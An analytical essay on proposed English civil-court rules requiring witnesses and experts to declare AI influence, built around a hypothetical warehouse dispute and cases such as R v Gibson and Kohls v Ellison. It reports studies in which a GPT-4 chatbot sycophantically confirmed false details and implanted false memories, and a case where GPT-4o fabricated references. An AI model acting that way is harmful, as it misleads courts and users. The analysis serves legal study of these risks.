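The exception for statements that legal representatives prepare and sign makes most sense for procedural matters. If Calder's solicitor asks for more time, the statement will mainly describe letters, deadlines and earlier orders. Mill Lane has the same documents and can point out mistakes. The solicitor also has a professional duty not to mislead the court, even if AI summarised the correspondence.

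The exception does not apply when the solicitor gives evidence as a witness of fact, because the court then depends on the solicitor's memory. Professional duties should stop the solicitor from lying about a meeting, but they do not prevent the solicitor from misremembering it after reading an AI-generated note.

Some solicitors' statements will cover both the history of a case and events the solicitor witnessed. Calder's solicitor might spend 20 paragraphs on the history and one on an offer that Mill Lane's finance manager made in a corridor outside court. The solicitor is a witness of fact for that offer. The rule committee could apply the declaration to that paragraph alone or to the whole statement. Applying it to the whole statement would prevent the solicitor from using AI for the history.

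Lawyers also often report what others have told them. If Mill Lane urgently needed an order to stop Calder from scrapping the compressor, its solicitor might write, "Ms Nair tells me that the engineer assured her the unit would cope." PD 32 allows this if the solicitor identifies the source. The solicitor did not hear the call and might claim the exception, even if AI had changed Nair's "thought" to "assured". PD 57AC would not prevent this, because it does not apply to statements for hearings before trial, and it lets trial witnesses report relevant things others told them. The exception would be safer if it did not cover another person's account of disputed events.

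### Statements before trial and parties without lawyers

The declaration would apparently cover Nair's statement at an early hearing as well as at trial, but the accounts by Legal Futures, Carolino and Local Government Lawyer do not confirm this.

The report also leaves open whether the declaration would apply to witnesses called by a litigant in person. It could, since PD 57AC already requires witnesses for unrepresented parties to sign the confirmation about their own words and drops only the lawyer's certificate. A litigant who questions a witness in writing should avoid leading questions and keep a full record of the questions and answers. But the rule committee may prefer to wait for the CJC's further work on litigants in person.

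If the new rule mentioned only witness statements, a witness could also avoid the declaration by swearing an affidavit, which is a sworn written statement. PD 32 allows a witness to choose an affidavit for a hearing before trial. Parties must use affidavits for certain applications, including those for freezing injunctions, which stop someone from disposing of assets. The committee could prevent this gap by naming both witness statements and affidavits in the rule.

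### Four uses of AI in Nair's statement

Suppose Nair says in her interview: "I asked about the summer. He sort of said it should be fine, he thought, as long as we weren't opening the doors all day. I can't remember his exact words." Whether she could sign depends on how this answer is written up in the statement.

Suppose the software transcribes Nair's words accurately, the solicitor checks the text against the recording, and Nair confirms that she said it. She could sign. She could also sign if the software had misheard a word and she or the solicitor had corrected it.

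A tool that tidies speech as it transcribes is the doubtful case. It might remove "sort of" and "he thought" as filler, although both show how tentative the engineer was. If nobody restored those words, AI would arguably have influenced the substance, even though the product is called a transcription tool. A solicitor who drafted from the tool's automatic summary without checking the transcript would run a greater risk. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reported a warning that social workers' use of such tools was already "impacting the integrity of written documents".

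Nair could sign if a grammar tool only added a missing comma or corrected "their" to "there", because her evidence would be unchanged. She could not sign if it changed her answer to "He said it would be fine provided we kept the doors closed", because that wording makes the engineer sound sure and his condition about the doors much stricter, which might help Calder.

Many edits will fall between these two. "He thought it should be fine, as long as we weren't opening the doors all day" keeps the doubt and the condition but loses "sort of". Nair could probably sign, although a cautious solicitor would restore her words. An editing tool might also cut the last sentence of her answer, "I can't remember his exact words", because it adds little to the story, but PD 57AC requires witnesses to say how well they remember important disputed matters.

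Nair exchanged 60 emails with Calder between March and July. If she rereads the relevant ones herself instead of using an AI summary, AI has no part in her evidence. She would have to list those emails under PD 57AC, but she could sign the declaration.

But Nair could not sign the declaration if the solicitor gave her an AI summary stating that "Calder confirmed the unit was suitable for summer use" and she included this in her account of the call, because AI would have supplied part of the substance. The solicitor should not show her the summary for this purpose anyway. PD 57AC lets witnesses refresh their memory only from documents they created or saw while the facts were fresh, and Nair had never seen the summary before. A trial statement also should not contain a narrative built from documents, whether a person or AI summarised them.

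The answer is less clear if only the solicitor read the summary and used it to choose which emails to discuss with her. AI would have affected the topics but perhaps none of the answers, and Nair may not even know it was used. Law360 found lawyers worried about this kind of routine preparation.

For a full AI draft, the solicitor uploads the interview transcript and asks AI to write the witness statement. Even if every fact in the draft comes from the interview, AI determined the order, the emphasis and most of the words. Nair could not sign, because the word "generated" directly covers this use.

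A criminal case shows how far such a draft can move from its source. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, described *R v Gibson*, in which a police officer uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". These statements tell the court how a crime affected the victim. The officer also wanted this one to meet a higher category of harm in the sentencing guideline and to make a judge weep. The statement drew on the victim's interview, but the officer had told the software to aim for the highest sentence.

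The Civil Procedure Rules do not apply to criminal cases, so the proposed declaration would not have covered that statement. But a civil solicitor could give very similar instructions, and a reader comparing the statement with the transcript might find no invented facts.

If Nair rewrote an AI draft in her own words, her position would still be doubtful, because she might keep its structure or adopt its version of the call. Her solicitor would be safer discarding the draft and returning to the recording. The Civil Justice Council pointed out in February that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of interviews. PD 57AC requires such a record when the lawyer interviews the witness. The rule committee could usefully extend that requirement to other courts, since a record would let Nair and her solicitor check what AI had changed before she signed.

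### Evidence in another language

Under PD 32, a witness must make the statement in their own language. Lawson's *CPR Witness Statements* (2023) discusses an appeal about whether a multilingual claimant could comply by making a statement in English. For trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, a witness's own language under PD 57AC includes any language in which they are fluent enough to give oral evidence and face cross-examination.

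If the statement is in a foreign language, the party must file both the original and the certified translation, and the translator must sign the original. The rule does not require a particular qualification, but the translator must be a person who will take responsibility for the translation, which AI software cannot do. None of the published accounts of the final report mentions a change to this rule.

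Suppose Mill Lane also calls Tomasz, a forklift driver who speaks little English. He says in Polish that he did not usually stack pallets against the vents. An AI translation that left out "usually" would turn a damaging admission into a denial. Calder could find the error by checking the original, which is a good reason to keep requiring parties to file the original, but a judge who does not read Polish would probably not notice the error.

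Tomasz could probably sign the AI declaration if he had made his Polish statement without AI and AI was only used afterwards to translate it into English, because the statement he signed would be unaffected. It would be less clear whether he could sign if the solicitor had interviewed him through a live translation app and drafted the statement from its output, since the app's mistakes could end up in the Polish original. The committee could apply the declaration to the original and rely on the translator's certificate for the English version.

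At an assumed rate of 15p a word, a certified translation of a 4,000-word statement would cost £600. Mill Lane could afford that in a claim for £240,000 of lost stock, but someone suing over £2,000 in unpaid wages might have to leave out a helpful witness. In February the CJC did not want to discourage appropriate use of AI translation by people without access to paid translators. It also asked whether anyone needed to inquire further if a human translator used AI but was willing to certify the result. Allowing this would probably cut the cost while keeping a responsible person involved, provided the translator actually checked the text.

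Parties are already offering AI translations as evidence. In a note on *AA v SOSHD* (2026), Lee discussed an immigration tribunal's approach to a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated, including how much weight the letter deserved. Tribunals have their own rules, but a civil judge given an uncertified translation would have a similar problem.

### If the declaration is false

The statement of truth in PD 32 begins "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true." It also includes a warning that anyone who makes a false statement without an honest belief in its truth may face proceedings for contempt of court. If the AI declaration formed part of the witness statement, the warning would cover it. If it went on a separate form, a witness could argue that the statement of truth did not apply. The committee can avoid this argument by requiring the declaration in the body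 of the witness statement.

A mistake is not enough for contempt. If AI had rewritten Nair's words but she believed that her solicitor had only typed them up, she would have an honest belief in her declaration. If she had instead asked a chatbot to strengthen her account and then declared that no AI had influenced it, she would have known that her declaration was false, even if everything she said about the call was true.

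The rule also applies to anyone who "causes" a false statement. A solicitor who used AI to rewrite Nair's evidence, hid this from her and gave her the declaration to sign could therefore face contempt proceedings, even though Nair had done nothing wrong.

Anyone bringing contempt proceedings over a false statement of truth needs the court's permission. The criminal standard of proof and the two-year maximum sentence apply to witnesses as they do to lawyers. If Nair deliberately repeated a false denial on oath at trial, and the denial was material to the case, she could also be prosecuted for perjury. Contempt proceedings and a perjury prosecution would both be unlikely if AI had made a minor change and the underlying evidence was true.

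A judge has more practical options. Under PD 57AC, the court can strike out all or part of a statement, order a new draft, make the party pay costs or require the witness to give evidence in chief orally. In other civil courts, judges have general powers to control evidence. PD 32 also lets them refuse to admit a statement that breaks the rules on form, or disallow the costs of preparing it.

Striking out Nair's statement could be unfair to Mill Lane if the company had not known about the chatbot, because it might lose its only evidence of the call. It would often be better to have the witness give evidence orally. Mill Lane's barrister would have to ask Nair open questions about what the engineer said, and the judge would hear her answers before Calder's barrister cross-examined her. He or she would also ask Nair why she had signed a false declaration.

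## When has AI influenced a witness's evidence, and can a declaration reveal it?

According to Law360, the main objection to the witness declaration is that "influenced" might cover routine preparation and research. A solicitor can easily tell Priya Nair not to let a chatbot write her statement, but will find it much harder to tell her whether AI has influenced an account she wrote herself.

Suppose Mill Lane's phone system used AI to summarise her March call with Calder's engineer and emailed her the summary that afternoon. Under PD 57AC, she could refresh her memory from it because she read it while the call was fresh in her mind. But if she rereads it before her interview and then recalls that the engineer mentioned the door seals, AI may have influenced the substance of her statement. AI could also influence her statement if she looked up the July temperatures and read the AI answer at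 the top of the search results.

On a broad reading, AI has influenced a statement whenever the statement's substance would have been different without AI. That would cover the phone summary, the search and much of what law firms now do to prepare a case. A very narrow reading would cover only AI text that ends up in the statement, so "influenced" would add almost nothing to "generated". The rule committee could choose a definition in between, such as one covering AI that changed the meaning of the witness's account or supplied a fact the witness did not remember. That would fit the working group's aim, quoted by Legal Futures, of securing "the integrity of the witness's evidence".

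### Wording, selection and memory

AI can change how a witness expresses a fact, which facts go into the statement, or what the witness remembers. A witness is much more likely to notice some of these effects than others.

Nair has a reasonable chance of noticing a change of wording, especially if she can compare the draft with a recording of her interview. If she sees only the finished draft, she might accept "assured" as a fair description of what the engineer said.

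Nair would find it harder to notice an omission. Suppose her solicitor uses AI to list topics for the interview, and the list leaves out how often warehouse staff propped the cold-store door open. The solicitor doesn't ask about this, so Nair doesn't mention it. Every sentence in her statement is still true and in her own words, so she could sign the declaration in good faith.

If AI has altered the witness's memory, she probably can't tell, because a false memory can feel just like a true one. But she can still say whether she discussed the call with a chatbot, and roughly when, even if she doesn't know how the conversation affected her memory.

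The CJC decided to focus on the result of using AI. That result is what matters to the judge, but the witness is often poorly placed to know it, which is a weakness in the CJC's approach. She could more easily answer truthfully if asked which tools she used and what she used them for.

### Experiments on memory and opinion

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a two-and-a-half-minute silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. They randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups. One group took a memory test without being questioned beforehand. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

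One group answered in an online survey, and another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group used a chatbot running on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to confirm false answers and elaborate on them. All four groups then took the memory test, and most participants took it again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants said they remembered.

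| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Misleading questions doubled the rate of false memories even without AI. The scripted chatbot's rate did not differ significantly from the survey's, but GPT-4's replies raised the rate almost ten percentage points above the scripted chatbot's. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

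The GPT-4 group was also about twice as confident in its false memories as the group that was asked no questions, scoring 1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. It was still more confident a week later, but the gap in false memories had narrowed from about 26 points to 16 because the group that was asked no questions made more mistakes by then.

The survey result supports a point the working group made when it reported on the consultation. According to Legal Futures, the group recognised that many concerns about AI overlapped with existing principles for preparing and testing evidence. A solicitor can also distort a witness's memory by asking leading questions.

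Other experiments have tested whether AI writing tools change opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and shifted their own views in a survey afterwards.

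To study how AI suggestions influence writers, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 writers while replaying each one's session on screen. The AI assistant offered a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers who saw a suggestion about a topic were much more likely to cover that topic in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers did not notice the influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

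Editing an AI draft may not undo its effect on a reader. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people gave their opinions on political questions, and an AI model wrote a paragraph for each person, who edited it until it reflected their view. Another 10,017 people rated these paragraphs and ones the same writers had written unaided, without knowing which were which. Even after editing, the AI drafts distorted how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. A judge might likewise form a different impression of Nair from an AI draft than from her own writing, even if she had corrected everything she thought was wrong.

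### From the laboratory to a witness statement

The memory experiment was close to a worst case. The chatbot introduced false details and then praised people for agreeing with them, which an ordinary transcription tool would not do. The participants had watched strangers in a short video, whereas Nair took part in the conversation and can check her memory against emails from the same period. The chatbot used a model that is now several generations old, and current models might do better or worse.

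Other differences suggest that a chatbot could influence Nair more than it influenced the participants. They took the first memory test in the same session as the video, but Nair might not give her statement until a year after the call. By then she would remember less and would have had more opportunities to discuss the call with a chatbot. She also has a reason to prefer her employer's version. If she told a chatbot that the engineer had promised the unit would cope, it might agree and build on her account without anyone instructing it to. Chan and colleagues identified this tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy, as a likely cause of the greater confidence they measured. They also cited a study without AI in which 35% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, so people can form false memories of their own lives too.

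The writing experiments were about opinions, which may be easier to shift than memories of events. But witnesses often give evidence about impressions, such as how confident the engineer sounded or what Nair took him to mean.

Together, the experiments give good reason to believe that an AI interviewer can distort memory and that people can miss AI's influence on their writing. They cannot show how often either happens in civil cases, and the 36% figure is not an estimate of how many witness statements are unreliable.

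### R v Gibson: a statement written to raise a sentence

The Court of Appeal dealt with AI and witnesses in two criminal cases in 2026. In one, *R v Gibson*, a police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's statement. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to four offences, including inflicting grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and received 44 months in prison. He argued on appeal that the prosecution should not have relied on the statement.

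The Court of Appeal rejected this ground on 22 September. According to Dolan and Hill, the sentencing judge had recognised the statement for what it was and used only a few facts from it: that Gibson wore a balaclava, and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview. The court was satisfied that AI had not invented these facts and that the statement had not increased the sentence, but it called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no one should ever rely on such a statement in a criminal case.

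AI affected the wording and emphasis of this statement, and the courts could use the interview transcript to separate the victim's facts from Copilot's rhetoric. The rhetoric was also easy to spot because the officer had asked for something that would make a judge weep. A request for a plain, slightly stronger account would have left fewer signs.

### The Lewes prosecution: prepared answers for cross-examination

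The risk to a witness's memory was more serious in *R v FGD* (2026), a Court of Appeal case about a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court. The complainant was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant's account of where they had been at a particular time that evening. The complainant searched their cloud storage at home and brought screenshots to court the next day. The defence asked for a full download of the complainant's phone, and the trial judge, Recorder Hay, ordered one.

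The download revealed two documents containing a summary of what the complainant remembered, intended to show how "strong and consistent" the account was, and 24 likely questions from a defence lawyer with suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that it had.

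English law allows witness familiarisation, which means explaining how a trial works, but forbids coaching witnesses on their evidence. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal explained that even an honest witness may change the emphasis of their evidence to fit what seems a better account. Recorder Hay halted the prosecution because he decided that the AI documents amounted to coaching and that a fair trial had become impossible.

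Lady Justice May and two other judges reversed that decision on 4 June and ordered a retrial. Halting a prosecution is a last resort, and the judges could not tell which alternatives the Recorder had considered. The jury could have seen the documents, heard further cross-examination about them and received a strong warning from the judge. The complainant's main evidence was a recorded police interview, apparently given years before the complainant used AI, so the jury only needed to compare the suggested answers with what the complainant said in cross-examination.

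The judges added that human coaching usually happens in private, whereas everything this AI "coach" had provided was on record and could go before the jury. This is a good point, but the record was incomplete because the court did not know what the complainant had typed. The prompts might have shown whether the complainant wanted help staying calm under questioning or making the account more persuasive.

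The court still said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence, and that in an extreme case a judge might have to consider excluding the evidence.

### Why civil courts can follow these cases only in part

The ban on coaching applies in civil cases too, as Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) explained. Dolan and Hill argued that the court's criticism in *Gibson* should apply equally in every kind of court. They compared the problem to the one in *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), a civil case in which the judge struck out argument and commentary from a witness statement.

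The solution in the Lewes case is harder to apply in civil cases, because a civil witness rarely has an early recorded interview with the police. Nair's first formal account of the call may be her witness statement. If she had rehearsed with a chatbot before meeting the solicitor, there might be no earlier version to compare it with. A civil court would also be much less likely to order a download of her whole phone.

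Civil judges normally decide the facts themselves and give reasons, so a judge can accept the parts of Nair's evidence that the emails support and give less weight to the rest.

*Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a High Court dispute over what should happen to a dead person's body, is a closer guide. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* quoted the main passages. Neither party had a lawyer, and the court had ordered them to follow PD 57AC. The defendant and his former wife disclosed in their statements that a "digital assistant" had given them limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation. The assistant was ChatGPT, and they maintained that it had not added, removed or rearranged any words in their first drafts.

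Judge Klein did not have those drafts. He saw no good reason for two capable people with ordinary spelling checkers to use ChatGPT. He thought "digital assistant" might be ChatGPT's own phrase, or an attempt by the defendant to obscure what he had used. He could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and treated their evidence cautiously.

Disclosure alerted the judge to the problem, but he couldn't tell from it what ChatGPT had changed. He might have learned even less from the CJC's declaration. A witness who believed that ChatGPT had only corrected the spelling could declare that AI had not influenced the substance, without mentioning ChatGPT. The other side would then have less reason to ask for the first draft.

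### Can anyone prove that a declaration is false?

The Doughty Street Chambers article expressed growing doubt that software or people can reliably identify AI use in a legal document. A ban may be impossible to enforce without an admission, a clear record or an obvious sign of AI use. The author was also worried about satellite litigation.

Even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many statements. Suppose AI wrote parts of 100 out of 1,000 witness statements, and a detector flags 90 of them but also 5% of the other 900. Those 45 false positives would be a third of all the statements flagged. Lawyers' editing could add to the errors, since it already makes many genuine statements sound unlike the witness. No detector could show from the text that a chatbot had altered Nair's memory before she wrote her statement.

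Calder could get better evidence from Nair's prompts and drafts, but legal privilege may protect them. Litigation privilege generally covers confidential communications whose main purpose is to prepare for litigation, including a solicitor's interview notes and draft witness statements. It is less clear whether the privilege covers a witness's own conversation with a public chatbot. Mill Lane would have a stronger claim if its solicitor had asked Nair to use a secure tool for the case. If she had chosen to use a free chatbot herself, Calder could argue that the conversation was never confidential. Lady Justice May's warning that open AI tools may put personal information into the public domain would support that argument, although she was not ruling on privilege.

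Privilege does not protect communications intended to further a fraud. If Nair had asked a chatbot to invent a promise by the engineer, Calder would have a good chance of obtaining the conversation, provided it knew the conversation existed and she had not deleted it. Mill Lane could also give up privilege and produce the recording of Nair's interview to show that the words were hers, but the court might then order it to produce related documents that were less helpful.

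Cross-examination can reveal AI use that no detector would find. Calder's barrister could ask Nair which tools she had used, what she had typed and whether she still had the replies. The barrister could also ask her to describe the call without looking at her statement, or to explain a phrase she would not normally use. In the civil case *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta* (2026), the court rejected all of one claimant's evidence after it emerged that he was being coached through smart glasses while he gave it, according to Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026).

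But questioning does not always produce a clear answer. *AI in the family courts*, by julia507, gives a second-hand account of *M v F* (2026), in which long questioning about a witness's use of AI reportedly left the judge unsure how it had worked. A false memory is even harder to expose, because the witness can sincerely deny that anything has changed. And most civil cases settle before trial, so nobody cross-examines the witnesses.

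### Declarations and records

Records are better than declarations at showing what AI changed. Bhat and colleagues' software had logged each session, so they could trace the effect of AI suggestions that the writers had not noticed. In *Gibson*, the courts could go back to the interview. In *Godwin*, the judge could not check what the witnesses told him because the first drafts were missing. Reed Smith concluded from *Godwin*, in *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, that once someone has used AI, a court may be unable to separate cosmetic help from substantive influence.

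A useful record of Nair's evidence would include a recording of her first interview, the first draft and a history of later changes. It would be easy to keep, and would help her solicitor even if privilege prevented Calder from seeing it. But it would not include a conversation she had with a chatbot at home the night before the interview, so the solicitor would have to ask her about that.

The best reply supporters of the declaration can make is that its main purpose is to make witnesses and lawyers stop and check, which it can do even if nobody ever proves a declaration false. A solicitor who has to put the declaration in front of Nair has a strong reason to ask what she used and to explain why it matters, since Nair may have thought of the chatbot as harmless practice.

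The prospect of a declaration may already be having this effect. Before the final report came out, Reed Smith advised lawyers to set rules at the start of every case about which AI tools witnesses could use, and urged firms to review their practices to prepare for mandatory declarations. Dolan and Hill also suggested changing the statement of truth so that the person signing either confirms that the statement is their own and not produced by AI, or discloses that AI helped. They noted that House of Lords committees had recently adopted the second approach for written evidence.

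Nobody appears to have tested whether such a declaration changes how witnesses behave. Its timing is also a problem, because Nair would sign it at the end, when a chatbot might already have affected her memory. The rule committee could require her solicitor, before the first interview, to warn her about AI and ask what she has already used. It could also add a factual question to the declaration about whether and how she used AI to write, change or rehearse her account. Nair could answer that from her own knowledge, and the judge could then decide how much the AI had influenced her evidence.

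## What would an expert witness have to declare?

Expert witnesses could use AI to help with the substance of their reports, provided they declared this use in enough detail for the other parties and the court to test the evidence. The existing rules require experts to explain their sources and methods but do not mention AI.

### The duties experts already have

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules governs expert evidence. Rule 35.3 requires experts to help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. In the cold-store dispute, Owen Hale must tell the court if the temperature logs support Calder's theory about the blocked vents.

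Under Practice Direction 35 (PD 35), an expert's report should be their own independent work. It must list the literature and other material the expert relied on, and separate facts the expert knows personally from facts that others supplied. Where specialists disagree, the expert must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for their own view. If someone else carried out a test or measurement, the expert must say who did it, what qualifications that person had and whether the expert supervised the work.

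The rule about tests nearly covers AI. Hale would have to say if a human assistant had measured the compressor, but the rule would not clearly apply if an AI model had analysed the logs, because it assumes that a person did the work.

Experts also sign a special statement of truth. In his, Hale confirms that his report contains his "true and complete professional opinions". He could not honestly sign this if he had copied a conclusion from a chatbot without considering it, but he could if a chatbot had suggested the conclusion and he had come to agree with it. Calder might then never learn where the conclusion came from. The new declaration would require Hale to disclose that it came from a chatbot.

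An expert who made a false declaration could be in contempt of court. In *Liverpool Victoria Insurance v Zafar* (2019), the Court of Appeal confirmed that contempt can include signing a report without caring whether a statement in it is true.

### Why experts may use AI for substance

Priya Nair's evidence is useful because she took part in the telephone call, and AI cannot add to what she heard. Hale was not there when the cold store warmed up, but the court wants his knowledge and reasoning. Experts have always drawn on published research, instruments and other people's tests. Software that finds a pattern in 50,000 temperature readings could improve his opinion if he can check the pattern and explain why it matters.

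The parties can also test an opinion in ways that do not work for a witness's memory. Calder can send Hale written questions and have its own expert repeat his analysis. The judge can order the two experts to meet and list the points they disagree on. These checks are easier if Hale has explained how he reached his conclusions. The declaration would be especially valuable where the court appoints a single joint expert for both sides, as it often does in smaller claims, because neither side may have its own specialist to notice a mistake.

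### What the declaration would contain

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, described its thinking in a speech to experts in November 2026. According to So, the group envisaged that the declaration might include the method the expert used, confirmation that using AI was appropriate and, "exceptionally although not always", the name of the tool. This is less demanding than the February proposal, which would have required experts to explain every non-administrative use of AI and name the tools.

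Smith's published remarks do not define the exceptional cases. The AI tool's name matters most when someone else needs to repeat the analysis, since two AI models might find different patterns in Hale's temperature logs. If Hale had used AI only to shorten his description of the logs, Calder could check the description against them without knowing the name. On that reasoning, experts who use AI to analyse data would often have to name the tool. The rule committee could require the name whenever others need it to check the result.

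According to Local Government Lawyer, experts would have to make a declaration only where AI had generated or influenced the substantive content of their report. A report without a declaration could therefore come from an expert who had not used AI, who had used it but thought it had no influence, or who had forgotten to mention it. "Influenced" is also ambiguous, so two careful experts could make different decisions about the same use. It would be clearer if every expert stated in their report whether AI had affected the substance and, if so, how.

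The changes would affect at least two texts:

- The Civil Procedure Rules. The new declaration could go into Part 35 itself or into paragraph 3.3 of PD 35, where the February proposal would have put it, as the law firm Kennedys explained in *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*.
- The *Guidance for the Instruction of Experts in Civil Claims 2014*. According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), a membership body for experts, the CJC recommended adding good practice guidelines on AI.

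The CJC produced the 2014 guidance, so it may be able to revise that guidance before the rule committee finishes its work. The Expert Witness Institute reported in 2025 that Birss expected the CJC to review the guidance. It matters because Practice Direction 35 requires every expert to confirm in their report that they are aware of it.

### An illustration: a valuer who used AI to sort sales data

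Suppose two sisters disagree about the value of a house they have inherited, and one of them instructs a valuer. The valuer uses an AI model to pick comparable sales from a long list. The choice of comparables affects the valuation, so AI has influenced the substance of the report. The valuer might write the following declaration, which is only an illustration and not official wording:

> I used an AI model to sort 600 records of local house sales. I told it to select detached houses with three or four bedrooms that sold within two miles of the property in the year before the valuation date. I read all 42 records it selected and a random sample of 100 of the 558 it rejected. I found one sale that the model should have selected, and added it. I then chose the eight closest comparables, adjusted their prices for size and condition, and reached the valuation myself. I consider this use of AI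 appropriate because I could check the results against the records. I have kept my instructions to the model and its results.

This declaration would give the other sister's valuer a lot to test. One mistake in a sample of 100 suggests about five more among the 458 rejected records that nobody read, although an estimate based on one mistake is very rough. If one of the missing sales was the house next door, it could change the valuation. The other valuer can apply the same criteria to the records by hand, so the declaration doesn't need to name the model. "AI assisted with my market research" would also be true, but it would give the other side almost nothing to test.

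### Kohls v Ellison: invented references in an expert's declaration

The legal training company Bond Solon noted that the CJC's interim report cited a Minnesota case, *Kohls v Ellison*. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a state politician, asked a federal court to suspend a state law against some political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The state's Attorney General, Keith Ellison, relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception. In American courts, a declaration is a written statement that the witness signs under penalty of perjury.

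Hancock used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help with the first draft. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) described how he typed "[cite]" in his prompts where he planned to add references later. GPT-4o replaced these markers with invented references, and he did not notice. Hancock knew and agreed with the three points that needed references, and he had meant to cite one of his own articles for one of them. The opinions were therefore his, but a reader could not check them against the sources he appeared to cite.

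Ellison admitted that the declaration contained significant errors and asked to file a corrected version. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), which represented the plaintiffs, objected in its 4 December filing that Hancock had not previously disclosed his use of AI and that Ellison had not withdrawn the declaration.

In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude* of 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's evidence and refused to accept a corrected version. She objected that an expert on the dangers of AI had "fallen victim to the siren call of relying too heavily on AI", but she did not criticise the use of AI for research. Losing the expert did little immediate harm to Ellison's case, because he still defeated the request to suspend the law at that stage, according to Eric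 Goldman's blog post *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law*.

The CJC's recommendation would probably have required Hancock to declare his use of GPT-4o, because it had supplied part of the basis for his opinions. A statement saying only that AI had helped with the draft would have alerted both sides, but might not have prevented the mistake, because Hancock did not know the references were invented and might have assumed he had added them himself. Also having to explain how he had checked the AI's work would have given him a strong reason to look up every reference before signing.

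The declaration would also have given Ellison's lawyers a reason to ask questions before they filed the evidence. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now have to ask experts whether they used AI and how they verified the results (reported in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI..."*, 2025), and English solicitors could already ask the same questions.

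AI-written analysis can be a bigger problem than false references. In the English family case *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help write a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and an addendum. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's work and could not give it much weight. It is much harder to tell whether a judgement about someone's parenting came from the social worker or from Copilot than to expose an invented article. The CJC's declaration would not apply here, because family courts have their own rules.

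### How many experts use AI?

The best available figures come from Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025), which the company ran online with the Law Society Gazette in September 2025. Of the 525 experts who took part, 106 (20%) had used AI as expert witnesses, compared with 9.31% in the 2024 survey. In the 2025 survey, 89% supported specific guidance on AI.

Even in a random sample of this size, the 20% figure could be wrong by three or four percentage points. The experts chose to take part, so this sample was not random, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. About 71% worked in medicine or healthcare, so the results may not represent engineers or accountants. The company also sells training to experts, so it stands to gain from their demand for guidance.

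The word "used" was also unclear. Some respondents counted ordinary Google searches, and one, asked to describe their use, said they had not used AI but were sure they would. Others may have answered no because they did not realise their software contained AI. The rise since 2024 is probably real, but its size is uncertain because different people may have answered each year.

No 2026 edition of the survey appears to have come out by early December. Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026), a preview of that November's conference, still relied on the 2025 edition.

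Experts' descriptions of how they used AI are more useful than the percentages for judging the CJC's proposal. The table applies the recommended test to some of these descriptions. The assessments are inferences, because the rule committee has not drafted the test.

| Use described by an expert | Would it need a declaration? |
|---|---|
| Checking grammar and punctuation | Probably not |
| Rephrasing paragraphs for clarity | Only if the meaning or emphasis changed, though declaring it would be safer |
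| Turning bullet points from interviews with parents into sentences | Probably, because AI wrote part of the evidence |
| Summarising long statements | Yes, if the expert relied on the summary instead of the originals |
| Calculating results from data | Yes, if the opinion depends on them |
| Debating with ChatGPT to challenge the expert's own opinions | Yes, if the debate changed the opinion or the reasons for it |

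Some experts already disclose their use of AI. One includes a standard statement in every report that lists uses such as transcription and statistics, and says that a person checks all the results and that AI did not write any of the opinions. Another puts AI-generated background information in an appendix with the question asked and the date of the search. The appendix is closer to what the CJC wants because it describes how the expert used AI in that particular case.

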